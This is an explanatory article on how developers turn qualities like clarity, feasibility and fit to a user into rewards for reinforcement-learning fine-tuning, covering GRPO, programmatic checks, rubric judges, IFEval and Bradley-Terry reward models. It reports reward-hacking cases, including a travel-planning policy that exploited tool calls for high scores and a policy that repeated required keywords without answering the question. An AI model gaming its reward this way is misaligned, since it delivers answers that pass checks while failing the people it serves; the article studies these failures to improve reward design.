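# Rewarding clarity, feasibility and fit to a user's preferences when fine-tuning language models

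## What does it take to turn "clear" or "feasible" into a reward?

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then fine-tune it by adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until it answers requests the way they want. One common method is reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the policy, produces answers, and a scorer gives each answer a number, called the reward. The training program then changes the weights to make high-reward answers more likely. For a sum or a piece of code, a program can compute the reward by checking whether the answer works. But no formula exists for much of what people want from an assistant, such as clarity in an explanation, feasibility in a plan, and fit to the person who asked. Developers approximate these qualities, or criteria, and the policy learns to produce answers that score well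 on the approximation.

### The training loop

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a repeated cycle. The model being trained receives a prompt and produces several answers, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. A scorer gives each answer a reward. The training program then makes the higher-scoring answers more probable, and the cycle starts again with new prompts. Anything that returns a number can serve as the scorer, including a set of software tests or a second language model, because the method doesn't require a formula for how a small change of wording would change the score.

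A widely used version is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each answer with the others that the policy gave to the same prompt. If the group has G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the "advantage" of answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

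Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.22, so their advantages are roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. The update makes the last two answers more likely and the first two less likely, in proportion to their advantages, and a cap limits how far a single update can move the policy.

This arithmetic has consequences for anyone who wants to score clarity. A scorer that is too generous by the same amount to every answer does no harm, because the mean absorbs the error. A scorer that can't tell the answers apart is useless: as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out, a group whose answers mostly get the same score contributes almost nothing to training, however many of them were wrong. A grader that gives every decent plan eight out of ten therefore teaches nothing about which plan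 is clearer. The division by the standard deviation also magnifies small gaps. With scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, the last answer gets an advantage of about 1.7, more than the best answer got in the first example, and if that 0.02 was noise in the scorer then the policy learns from noise. (Some versions skip the division. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) only subtracts the mean.)

The loop also can only reinforce what the policy produces. Clay and colleagues tested this by rewarding models for writing one particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned, after a slow start, to do so reliably, but a smaller model that began at about 0.5% never learned it. The researchers argue that partial credit helps because a reward that rises as answers get closer to the target can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows. This is one advantage of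 graded scores over pass or fail.

Other methods use the same scores differently. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), from which GRPO derives, compares each answer's score with the prediction of a separate value model, which is trained alongside the policy and is typically about as large. Online DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) samples new answers from the policy, pairs the best-scoring with the worst-scoring, and trains the policy to favour the better one. Best-of-N sampling generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This does not change the model's weights unless developers then fine-tune it on the selected answers.

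Using answers generated during training seems to matter more than the choice between online DPO and GRPO. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained the same 8-billion-parameter model in several ways. On open-ended requests, a GPT-4 grader preferred the model's answers to a fixed set of comparison answers 83% of the time after online DPO and 75% after GRPO, up from 27% before training. Ordinary DPO, which used answers collected before training began, reached 53%. In mathematics, online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well. Both methods train the policy to produce whatever the scorer favours, so faults in the scorer affect both.

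Reward hacking means raising the reward while the quality it should measure stalls or falls. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports a case from travel planning. The reward climbed steadily during training, but the researchers read the transcripts and found that all of them had collapsed into one pattern. The policy had apparently learned that calling the planning tool ended the conversation and, with certain inputs, reliably earned a high score. The original scheme scored the harder constraints only once a plan had met all the easy ones, and the researchers responded by pairing each easy constraint with its own hard one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes rewards that a program can verify as more resilient to hacking, which is plausible, but the travel case shows that they can still be hacked.

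Developers usually limit how far training changes the model with a KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's word probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference copy, normally the model before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises the average reward minus some multiple of that divergence. Clay and colleagues say the penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking and keep the model's language fluent. But it resists changes that improve plans as much as changes that exploit the reward. Some developers weaken or omit it, which makes the result depend more on the scorer. DeepSeek found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training without an effective penalty even where a language model marked medical answers against written criteria.

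### Where the number comes from

The simplest scorer is a programmatic check, which is code that decides whether an answer meets a condition without using a model. For mathematics problems, Lanchantin and colleagues used a tool that compares the policy's final answer with a reference answer and treats 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. For code, the check runs the program against tests. Programmatic checks suit both subjects because the right answer doesn't depend on who asks, and checking an answer takes far less work than solving the problem. The check also returns the same result every time. Lanchantin and colleagues still had to remove proofs, which can't be assessed by comparing final answers, and multiple-choice questions, where a guess can earn the reward without any useful reasoning. These checks can assess whether an answer is correct but not whether it is clear, since a program that passes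 all its tests may still be unreadable.

When no reference answer exists, developers can train a reward model to score answers using preference pairs, each of which consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one a person preferred. The Bradley-Terry model is the usual way to turn these choices into scores. A scalar reward model outputs only a number, while a generative one writes a verdict, often with its reasoning. Lanchantin and colleagues used a scalar model for everyday requests taken from real conversations with ChatGPT. Training a reward model requires many comparisons, and Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, warn that such models tend to rely on surface features such as the length or formatting of an answer.

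The remaining option is a judge (also called a "verifier" or "grader"), a language model that developers prompt to grade answers. In the simplest arrangement that Gunjal and colleagues tried, the judge reads the prompt and the answer and gives a mark from 1 to 10. They compared this with judging by rubric, a weighted list of criteria. The judge can mark each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is then the weighted share of criteria met. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that a single mark collapses many qualities into one coarse signal, whereas separate criteria show where an answer falls short. But a rubric still requires judgement, because a model has to interpret criteria such as "the plan is unhurried".

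Developers combine these sources. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with a generative one that grades using rubrics and so differs little from a judge. The policy itself does this grading, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers.

### A two-day trip under 200 euros

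A traveller asks for a two-day city plan that costs less than 200 euros, and mentions that they hate rushing. A good answer has to meet very different kinds of criteria.

| Criterion | What a program can settle | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Costs less than 200 euros | The total, given a list of prices | Almost nothing |
| Places are open and journeys fit | Opening hours and timetables in a database | Queues, walking speed, closures the database lacks |
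| Clear | Whether each day has times and addresses | Whether this reader can follow it |
| Unhurried | Number of sights, hours out, length of breaks | Whether the day feels rushed |
| Right for this person | Whether the plan covers the interests they named | Whether they would enjoy it |

A program can check a plan's cost by adding up the prices. DeepSeek built a class of training tasks on conditions of this kind, and its published example is a three-day trip from Hangzhou. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, the day's two restaurant meals must together cost less than 350 yuan, both restaurants must have at least four stars, and the afternoon's ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. Finding a plan that meets every condition takes a long search, but a short program can check one. This makes "feasible", in the narrow sense of breaking no stated condition, as easy to reward as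 a correct answer in arithmetic.

In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined more than 300,000 requests to a trip-planning service run by Trip.com. Only 22.4% of users ticked items on a detailed checklist of preferences. Another 38.3% wrote a request in their own words, and 39.3% gave only a destination and a duration.

The reward that Qu and colleagues built for this service follows the same division as the table. Code first checks a plan's format and basic feasibility, including opening hours and the order of activities, and a plan that fails can't outscore one that passes. Further rules approximate pacing and sensible routes. A language-model judge scores what the rules can't, such as whether the plan meets a free-form request. But when they trained a policy with GRPO, scoring eight plans per request, they used only the rules. They feared that using a language model to score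 plans during training would invite reward hacking, as Goodhart's law predicts when a measure becomes a target. The choice was defensible, but it meant that the score for meeting free-form requests played no part in training.

Model outputs show the same gap between the top and the bottom of the table. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on multi-turn travel planning. Plans from Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, the strongest model overall, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on dates, hotels, party size and budget, but only 0.39 on comfort and pace. All these scores come from deterministic rules. The researchers added travellers simulated by language models because a plan that passes the rules "may still feel tiring, rushed, or uncomfortable".

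### Vagueness, context and disagreement

"Unhurried" is hard to score for several reasons, and it helps to keep them apart because they call for different remedies.

One problem is that words like "feasible" and "relaxed" are vague. Nobody can say whether a fourth museum makes Saturday too full, but a scorer needs a cutoff. For a traveller who wants a relaxed trip, the Trip+ rules give full marks for up to three sights a day, half marks for four and none for five or more. Another rule checks that the day lasts no more than ten hours. These numbers are sensible, but on the count of sights alone, three palaces at opposite ends of the city score higher than four small galleries on one street. Developers can reduce vagueness by adding definitions, but some of the cutoffs will be arbitrary.

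A well-defined criterion can also change its meaning with the context. Under the same Trip+ rules, a plan whose busiest day has five sights scores 0 on that count for a relaxed traveller, 0.5 for a moderate one and 1 for someone who likes a dense schedule. "Clear" varies too, since directions that reassure a first-time visitor are clutter to someone who grew up in the city. More careful definitions don't solve this, because the scorer needs facts about the person that are often missing. The traveller in the example mentioned a dislike of rushing but perhaps not the pushchair or the bad knee. Such facts, which affect which answer is better but don't appear in the training data, are called hidden context.

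Competent people can also disagree, even when they share a definition and know the context. In the travel study, Qu and colleagues showed 1,468 pairs of plans to 203 professional travel planners, with three planners judging each pair. Both plans in each pair had already passed the feasibility checks, and the planners knew the destinations. They could choose either plan or reject both. Two planners gave the same verdict 71.69% of the time, compared with about a third of the time if they had picked among the three options at random. All three agreed on 59.00% of pairs.

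Those figures probably overstate pure disagreement. The planners worked from the request and never met the traveller, so one may have pictured a family and another a student, which would be hidden context again. Some of the splits must be mistakes. The study can't separate these causes. To do that, researchers would have to give every planner the same full description of the traveller and ask some of them twice.

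When experts disagree about the two-day trip, they are making different guesses about one person's taste, and the traveller can settle the matter. No single person can do that for an explanation written for thousands of readers, so whoever builds a reward for its clarity has to decide whose judgement the reward should reproduce, or find a way for it to reflect the disagreement.

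## Why can a written rule not check these criteria?

A developer who doesn't want to choose between disagreeing judges could write the criterion down as a rule and apply it to every answer. Papers call this a "rule-based reward" whether the rule is a programmatic check, such as a word count, or a sentence that a language model judges true or false of the answer, such as "the answer contains an apology". Code has to replace a criterion like "unhurried" with something it can measure, while a sentence can keep the original criterion but needs a model to interpret it.

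### What a program can decide

A program can check a condition when everything the test needs is in the answer or in a database, and when passing the test is the same as meeting the condition. The traveller's 200-euro budget is one such condition. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar distinction. The researchers extract the explicit conditions from each prompt, including length limits, counts, required or forbidden phrases, and formatting, and compile them into code. They use a model to judge anything about meaning or overall quality.

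Suppose the policy proposes this Saturday for the traveller who hates rushing: the palace at ten, the cathedral across the river at half past twelve, the botanical garden on the edge of town at three, and back to the hotel by six. A program can confirm that the day fits the budget, that all three places are open at those times and that a tram runs for each journey. Under the pacing rules of Trip+, the travel benchmark described earlier, the day also gets full marks for having three sights, and its eight hours are within the limit. But the plan could pass all these checks and still make the traveller rush, if each tram arrives only two minutes before a timed entry slot.

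A developer could add another rule requiring half an hour between arriving somewhere and going in. That rule would catch this plan, but it would also reject a pleasant morning in two museums that share a courtyard, and the policy could satisfy it by having the traveller wait half an hour outside each door. More rules would help with these cases too, but they would still measure only the timetable, and whether a timetable feels rushed depends partly on who is following it.

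Planning benchmarks have divided their scoring along these lines. TravelPlanner (Xie et al., 2024) separates "hard constraints" that the user states, such as budget, room type and cuisine, from "commonsense constraints" that users take for granted, such as a sensible route between cities. Code checks both kinds. GPT-4 met every condition on only 0.6% of the requests at the time, so the benchmark was hard enough without scoring whether a traveller would enjoy the trip. But even its commonsense rules are rough. One forbids eating at the same restaurant twice, so it would reject a plan that returns to a breakfast place the traveller liked. TripScore and Trip+ later added softer preferences, such as a comfortable pace.

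Another option is to change the criterion until code can check it. For *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, experts and coding agents turned scoring rubrics into programs. When code couldn't reliably verify a subjective item, the experts rewrote it as a concrete, observable property of the finished document. This makes the scores reproducible, but it also removes the original criterion from the evaluation. If "unhurried" is rewritten as "no more than three sights a day", nobody can tell from the scores where the two differ.

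### A formula for clarity

Readability formulas make the same kind of substitution for prose. The best known is Flesch Reading Ease, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948. It needs only the average length of a sentence and the average number of syllables in a word:

$$\text{score} = 206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Higher scores mean easier reading. Plain English usually falls between 60 and 70, and anything below 30 counts as very difficult. The formula has some sense behind it, since long sentences and long words do tend to make a text harder. But consider these directions for the city trip:

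> Go to the big one first. If it is shut, do the next bit and come back. Then take the tram from there to the old part. Eat when you get to it.

The text has 33 words in four sentences, and every word has one syllable. Its score is 206.8 − 8.4 − 84.6, or about 114, which is beyond the top of the usual 0 to 100 scale. A visitor couldn't follow it, because it doesn't name the big one, the next bit or the old part. Now compare:

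> Start at the National Archaeological Museum at ten on Saturday morning. Afterwards, walk to the university cafeteria, which opens at midday.

These directions have 21 words, two sentences and 45 syllables, which gives a score of about 15. The formula rates them as very difficult, mostly because they name the places.

The formula ignores what the words refer to and what order they are in, so reversing the words in every sentence leaves the score unchanged. If the two texts were the only answers in a GRPO group with this reward, the first would get the positive advantage, and training would teach the policy to leave out place names. An editor can still use the formula to find sentences that are too long in existing texts. The problem is worse when the formula is used as a reward, because the policy can shorten words and sentences in ways that a writer trying to be understood never would.

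### Training against checkable instructions

The Flesch score measures clarity poorly, so its failure might only show that developers need better tests. Checkable instructions are a fairer test of written rules, because a program can measure exactly what the user asked for. The usual test set is IFEval (2023), which has 25 types of constraint that short Python functions can check. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) gives two examples: write more than 200 words, and mention the keyword "AI" at least three times.

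Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that many models had learned the constraints in IFEval without learning to follow precise instructions in general. Leading models often scored above 80% on IFEval. The researchers then wrote IFBench, a test with 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it.

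They also trained models directly on such checks. The training prompts combined ordinary requests with several constraints at once, drawn from IFEval and from 29 further types that don't appear in IFBench. GRPO rewarded answers according to the constraints they met. To see what happened to the rest of the answer, the researchers used AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers to open-ended requests with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model:

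| Test | Before training | Trained on checks alone | Trained on checks plus a reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

Training on the checks made the model better at following constraints, including ones it hadn't been trained on. But its score on open-ended requests fell by more than a third. Its results in mathematics and general knowledge fell by only a point or two, so the training hadn't damaged its abilities in general.

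Pyatkin and colleagues compared a model's answers to IFEval and IFBench prompts before and after training. They removed the constraints from the prompts and asked GPT-4.1 how well each answer dealt with the remaining request. The trained model had met more of the constraints, but GPT-4.1 gave higher scores to the answers from before training. This suggests that a model can meet more constraints while doing the underlying task less well.

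In one extreme transcript, the prompt asked what price cut would maximise a flower shop's daily profit. It also required at least 972 words, the word "interview" at least five times, four other keywords including "shoulder" and "physical", and at least six highlighted passages. The policy repeated the required keywords in bold and did not solve the problem. The keyword checks worked correctly, but the reward did not depend on whether the response answered the pricing question.

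The researchers' remedy was to add a reward model, which scores the answer as a whole. If V is the reward from the checks, S is the reward model's score and α is a threshold near that model's average score, the final reward F is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > \alpha \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le \alpha \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

An answer full of repeated keywords now loses half a point, while a good answer that also meets the constraints gains a full point. This change recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19 points to about 4.5. The two runs differed in other ways, including the number of answers per prompt, so the extra reward may not explain the whole difference. The change also reintroduces the kind of learned scorer that programmatic checks were supposed to replace.

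### Compiling a rubric into Python

If one proxy is too crude, developers can combine many. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, propose a system called PAJAMA that turns a rubric into a set of programs. They wrote ten criteria, including "Clarity and Conciseness" and "Language Quality and Readability", and suggested measures like the Flesch score for the latter. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 candidate Python programs, each scoring an answer on one criterion.

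To compare two answers, each program scores both and votes for the one with the higher score, or abstains if the scores are too close. The researchers keep the programs that do best on a few hundred labelled pairs, which is typically around 15 of the 80 programs. A statistical model uses the pattern of agreement between programs to estimate how much weight to give each vote, then combines the votes into a verdict.

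On five sets of preference pairs, the committees picked the labelled winner 78.1% of the time on average, compared with 87.7% for GPT-4.1. A single program picked at random was right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A single program is therefore usually a weak clue to quality, and much of the committees' accuracy comes from combining these clues.

The average of 78.1% somewhat overstates the committees' performance. GPT-4 supplied the labels for two of the five test sets, and the committees did best on those, scoring 81% and 89%. On the two sets labelled only by humans, they scored 70% and 72%, against 80% and 76% for GPT-4.1. The researchers also dropped ties and pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, according to the July version of *Codifying the Judge* (2026). That is reasonable when comparing judges, but it removes many of the cases in which "clear" or "well organised"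 is hard to apply.

Huang and colleagues used the programs to label 20,000 preference pairs and trained a reward model on the labels, rather than using the programs' scores directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. The programs' 78% accuracy was measured on answers that other models had already written, so it doesn't show how accurate they would be on answers from a policy trained to maximize their scores. For instance, a count of linking words may correlate with logical structure in ordinary answers but stop doing so once the policy has learned that adding linking words raises its reward.

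*Compiling the Subjective* (Chauhan, 2026) describes judge code-guided reinforcement learning, in which a coding model translates a rubric into a separate Python scoring function for each training prompt, so that no language model has to grade answers during training. Chauhan reports that a policy trained this way scored 70.05 on creative-writing benchmarks, compared with 72.72 after training against a generative reward model, and that training ran more than twice as fast. This is the best evidence so far that code can substitute for judgement on open-ended writing.

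The method can save more computation by running one randomly chosen criterion out of nine on each answer. If the full reward is the average of the nine scores, the score on a random criterion equals that average in expectation, so the policy gets the same training signal on average, with more noise. But if the script for "empathy" counts sympathetic phrases, running it less often doesn't make it a better measure of empathy. Chauhan raises the same doubt about criteria such as "emotional resonance", and notes that the original work didn't test which criteria can still be measured once they are written as code. Chauhan also calls the execution of the scripts "non-hackable", but the flower-shop answer suggests that a policy can exploit what a program leaves out without tampering with it.

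### Why developers use code anyway

Checking with code is still popular despite these failures, and for good reasons. The most influential example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers and a required format, and chose these rules over learned reward models to reduce reward hacking. A confident tone or neat layout doesn't affect a program that compares a final answer with a reference. DeepSeek also avoided having to retrain a reward model whenever the policy learned to exploit it. It used this approach for reasoning tasks such as mathematics and coding, but still used reward models for general requests in the last stage of training.

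Programs are also cheaper and faster than a language model as a judge. *Codifying the Judge* estimates that labelling 20,000 pairs with GPT-4 would cost about 364 dollars. Having Claude write the 80 programs cost about 7 dollars, and they can label any number of further pairs for almost nothing. They judged about 439 pairs a second, while GPT-4.1 judged fewer than two. A developer whose training run scores millions of answers might not be able to afford the slower, more expensive scorer.

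Programs are also easier to inspect, but they can still be fooled. The researchers took pairs of equally good answers and altered one answer in each pair, for example by adding headings and emojis or inserting fake citations. The extra formatting changed the programs' verdict in 23% of cases, and the fake citations changed it in 20%. For Gemma-3-12B, a mid-sized language-model judge, the figures were 10% and 13%. The programs look better on the overall average mainly because swapping the order of the two answers never affects them, while it changed Gemma's verdict in 44% of cases.

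The scoring logic was readable, so a coding agent could find and remove the bonuses for bullet points and numbered lists. After this and similar edits, extra formatting changed the verdict in 14% of cases, down from 23%. The fix was incomplete, because the answer with extra formatting now won 53% of the time, up from 49%. Still, a developer can read a program to find the line that caused a bad verdict, which nobody can do with a language model's weights.

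*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) recommends programmatic checks wherever they exist, partly because small changes to a judge's set-up, such as the order of the options, can shift results by as much as a reported improvement. It also lists qualities for which such checks are missing or weak, including the coherence of long texts. Recent practice follows this division. In *Thomson* (2026), for example, code checks citation format and correct tool use, while language models judge open-ended qualities.

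### Rules that a language model applies

The other kind of rule-based reward also uses a checklist, but a model does the checking. An early example was DeepMind's 2022 chatbot, Sparrow. Researchers wrote rules for its behaviour, asked people to mark violations, and trained a reward model on those judgements.

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI dropped most of the human labelling in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They wanted a model to refuse dangerous requests politely and briefly without refusing harmless ones, and they broke this policy into short propositions. For instance, an answer to a dangerous request should contain a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, and shouldn't lecture the user. A language model estimated whether each proposition was true of an answer. The researchers combined these estimates into a score using a linear formula, with weights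 fitted to ranked examples, and added it to the score of an ordinary reward model. On a combined measure of avoiding unsafe answers and needless refusals, the trained model scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback.

These propositions suit the method because they are easy to judge. For example, most readers would agree on whether a reply contains an apology. OpenAI acknowledged that the method is harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a high-quality essay, and suggested leaving qualities like overall coherence to human feedback.

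AutoRule, the method that Wang and Xiong propose, goes further into that subjective territory and doesn't need people to write the rules. It starts from preference pairs. DeepSeek-R1 explains step by step why the preferred answer is better, and then extracts general rules from its own reasoning. After doing this for 256 pairs, it merges duplicates, which shrinks the list to 1 or 2% of its original size. During training, a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reads each answer and decides for every rule i whether the answer satisfies it, giving $s_i = 1$ for yes and $s_i = 0$ for no. With K rules, the reward is the share that the answer satisfies:

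$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i$$

Wang and Xiong rescale the fraction of rules satisfied, $R$, to $10R - 7.5$, so the rules increase an answer's reward only if it satisfies more than three quarters of them. They then add the score of a learned reward model and subtract a KL penalty.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with AutoRule beat GPT-4 Turbo in 21.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, after correcting for answer length. The best baseline, which used the same reward model without the rules, reached 16.8%. On held-out prompts from the dataset the rules came from, the advantage was much smaller, 77.2% against 76.1%. AutoRule also maintained its performance better over a second pass through the data, when two of the three baselines began to decline.

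The rules may account for less of the improvement than these figures suggest. In the main experiment, the prompt told the judge to answer yes only if the answer satisfied the rule and was concise. When Wang and Xiong removed the demand for conciseness, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell to 16.5%, and to 14.5% when they also removed the rescaling. Neither result beats the best baseline. A plain length penalty didn't produce the gain either (16.2%), so the gain may depend on combining the rules with the demand for conciseness. Testing this would require training a policy with a judge that assesses only conciseness.

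One of the rules reads "Balance thoroughness with brevity to prevent information overload while ensuring clarity." A program can average the judge's verdicts of 1 or 0 as easily as it can count words, but to reach a verdict on this rule, the judge has to decide how much information is too much, and for whom. The developer faced the same question before writing any rules. Splitting a criterion into propositions makes scoring easier only when the propositions are easier to judge than the criterion was, as with OpenAI's apologies. "The plan leaves at least an hour for lunch" would meet that condition, but "The plan is unhurried" would not, even alongside many other rules.

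Wang and Xiong measured how stable such verdicts are by having the judge repeat each one 100 times, with some randomness in its output, and counting how often it gave its more common verdict. The average was about 83%, which they consider highly consistent. A coin toss would score close to 50%, and a rule that counts words would score 100%. During training they turned the randomness off, so the same answer always got the same verdict, but this only hides the judge's uncertainty. Consistency also doesn't show that a verdict is right, since a judge can apply the same mistaken idea of clarity every time.

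## What does a reward model learn when the context is missing?

A developer who can't write a rule for how much information is too much can instead ask people which of two answers they prefer. Each person applies their own idea of "too much" without having to state it, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. But the training data usually contain only the prompt, the two answers and the choice, without recording who made it or what they wanted the answer for.

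### From choices to a score

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a reward r, and that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function σ turns a difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Developers take N preference pairs and adjust the reward model's weights to minimise

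$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum \log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

This loss is small when the chosen answers score well above the rejected ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only the differences matter, adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices, so a reward of 7 doesn't by itself mean that an answer is clear.

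The formula also has no place for the person choosing. Suppose people compare two explanations of how a vaccine works. Answer A uses an everyday comparison and answer B uses the technical terms. Of the readers, 60% are novices who favour A by 2 units of utility (how good the answer is for that reader), and 40% are experts who favour B by 4. If each reader chooses according to the formula, a novice picks A 88% of the time and an expert picks it only 2% of the time. Across the whole pool, A wins with probability

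$$0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-4) \approx 0.54$$

A reward model that fits these choices perfectly scores A about 0.14 higher than B. But the mean utility of A minus that of B is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so readers are better off with B on average.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the pooled choices exactly. The problem is that σ flattens out. An expert who favours B by 4 units already chooses it nearly every time, so a much stronger preference would barely change how often they choose it. If the experts favoured B by 40 units, A's share would fall only from 0.536 to 0.528, and the model would still rank A first.

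The lead of 0.14 matches neither the novices' preferences nor the experts', and although it is small, it can still cause large updates in training because GRPO magnifies small gaps. When opposite preferences balance, a shared reward model scores the two answers about equally, which satisfies neither side. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one user who wants a formal answer and another who wants a casual one.

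### Pooling works like a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how hidden context, such as the reader's expertise, affects a reward model. The labelling instruction can also be hidden context, if a developer merges data from annotators who looked for helpfulness with data from others who looked for harmlessness.

They proved that Bradley-Terry training on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. With n answers in the pool, and p(a, b) the pooled probability that a beats b, the Borda count is

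$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. The core of the proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to each answer's reward is zero, which means that the wins the model predicts for an answer equal the wins it had:

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b) = n \cdot BC(a)$$

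Both sums count an answer's comparison with itself as half a win. The left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

With only two answers, the Borda count reduces to a majority of the pooled choices, which is why A won. A third answer can overturn a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first even though three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. In the same way, which of two explanations gets the higher reward can depend on a third explanation that nobody much likes.

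The Borda count can also pass over a good compromise. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case in which one option has the highest utility overall but never comes first on any query, and loses to a rival by 3 points to 4. An explanation that suits both novices and experts tolerably well could lose in the same way. Developers can change the voting rule. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can make the ranking follow majority preferences. That would put blue first, but it wouldn't help the experts in the vaccine case, who were outvoted.

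Pooling does not harm the ranking if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation, independently, to every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the Borda ranking then matches the ranking by mean utility. This condition is a fair description of tired or careless raters, but it doesn't fit an answer that novices like and experts dislike.

They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by mean utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. This is because different populations can produce the same comparisons. In the vaccine example, A would also get a 54% share if every reader had a mild preference of 0.14 for it, and A would then be the right choice. Asking for ratings avoids the problem in principle, because ordinary least-squares regression on true utilities converges to their mean. But people would have to use the rating scale in the same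 way, and comparisons are often easier to make reliably. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes recording how long people take to choose, and finds that response times add information missing from the choices alone.

The damage has a limit when choices are noisy. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) considers people who choose by a Bradley-Terry formula in which β sets how sharply their choices follow their utilities. The best available average utility is then at most

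$$\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}\right)^2$$

times that of the Borda winner. This factor is about 1.2 when β is 1 and about 4.3 when β is 4. The limit loosens as people become more consistent, because someone who wavers reveals through the frequency of each choice how much they care, and someone who never wavers doesn't.

All this takes mean utility as the standard, which is itself a judgement. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot used mostly by customers from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the pooled reward teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Maximising mean utility would give a better result here, because the grant matters a great deal to a few students and reading about it bothers the rest very little. But the researchers also warn that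 catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a vote is less exposed to that risk.

### Learning a distribution of rewards

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and predicts choices by

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

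where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread represents variation between contexts, so it needn't shrink as the data grow. Comparing the variation between answers' means with the total variation gives a measure called r², and a low value suggests that much of what drives people's choices is missing from the input.

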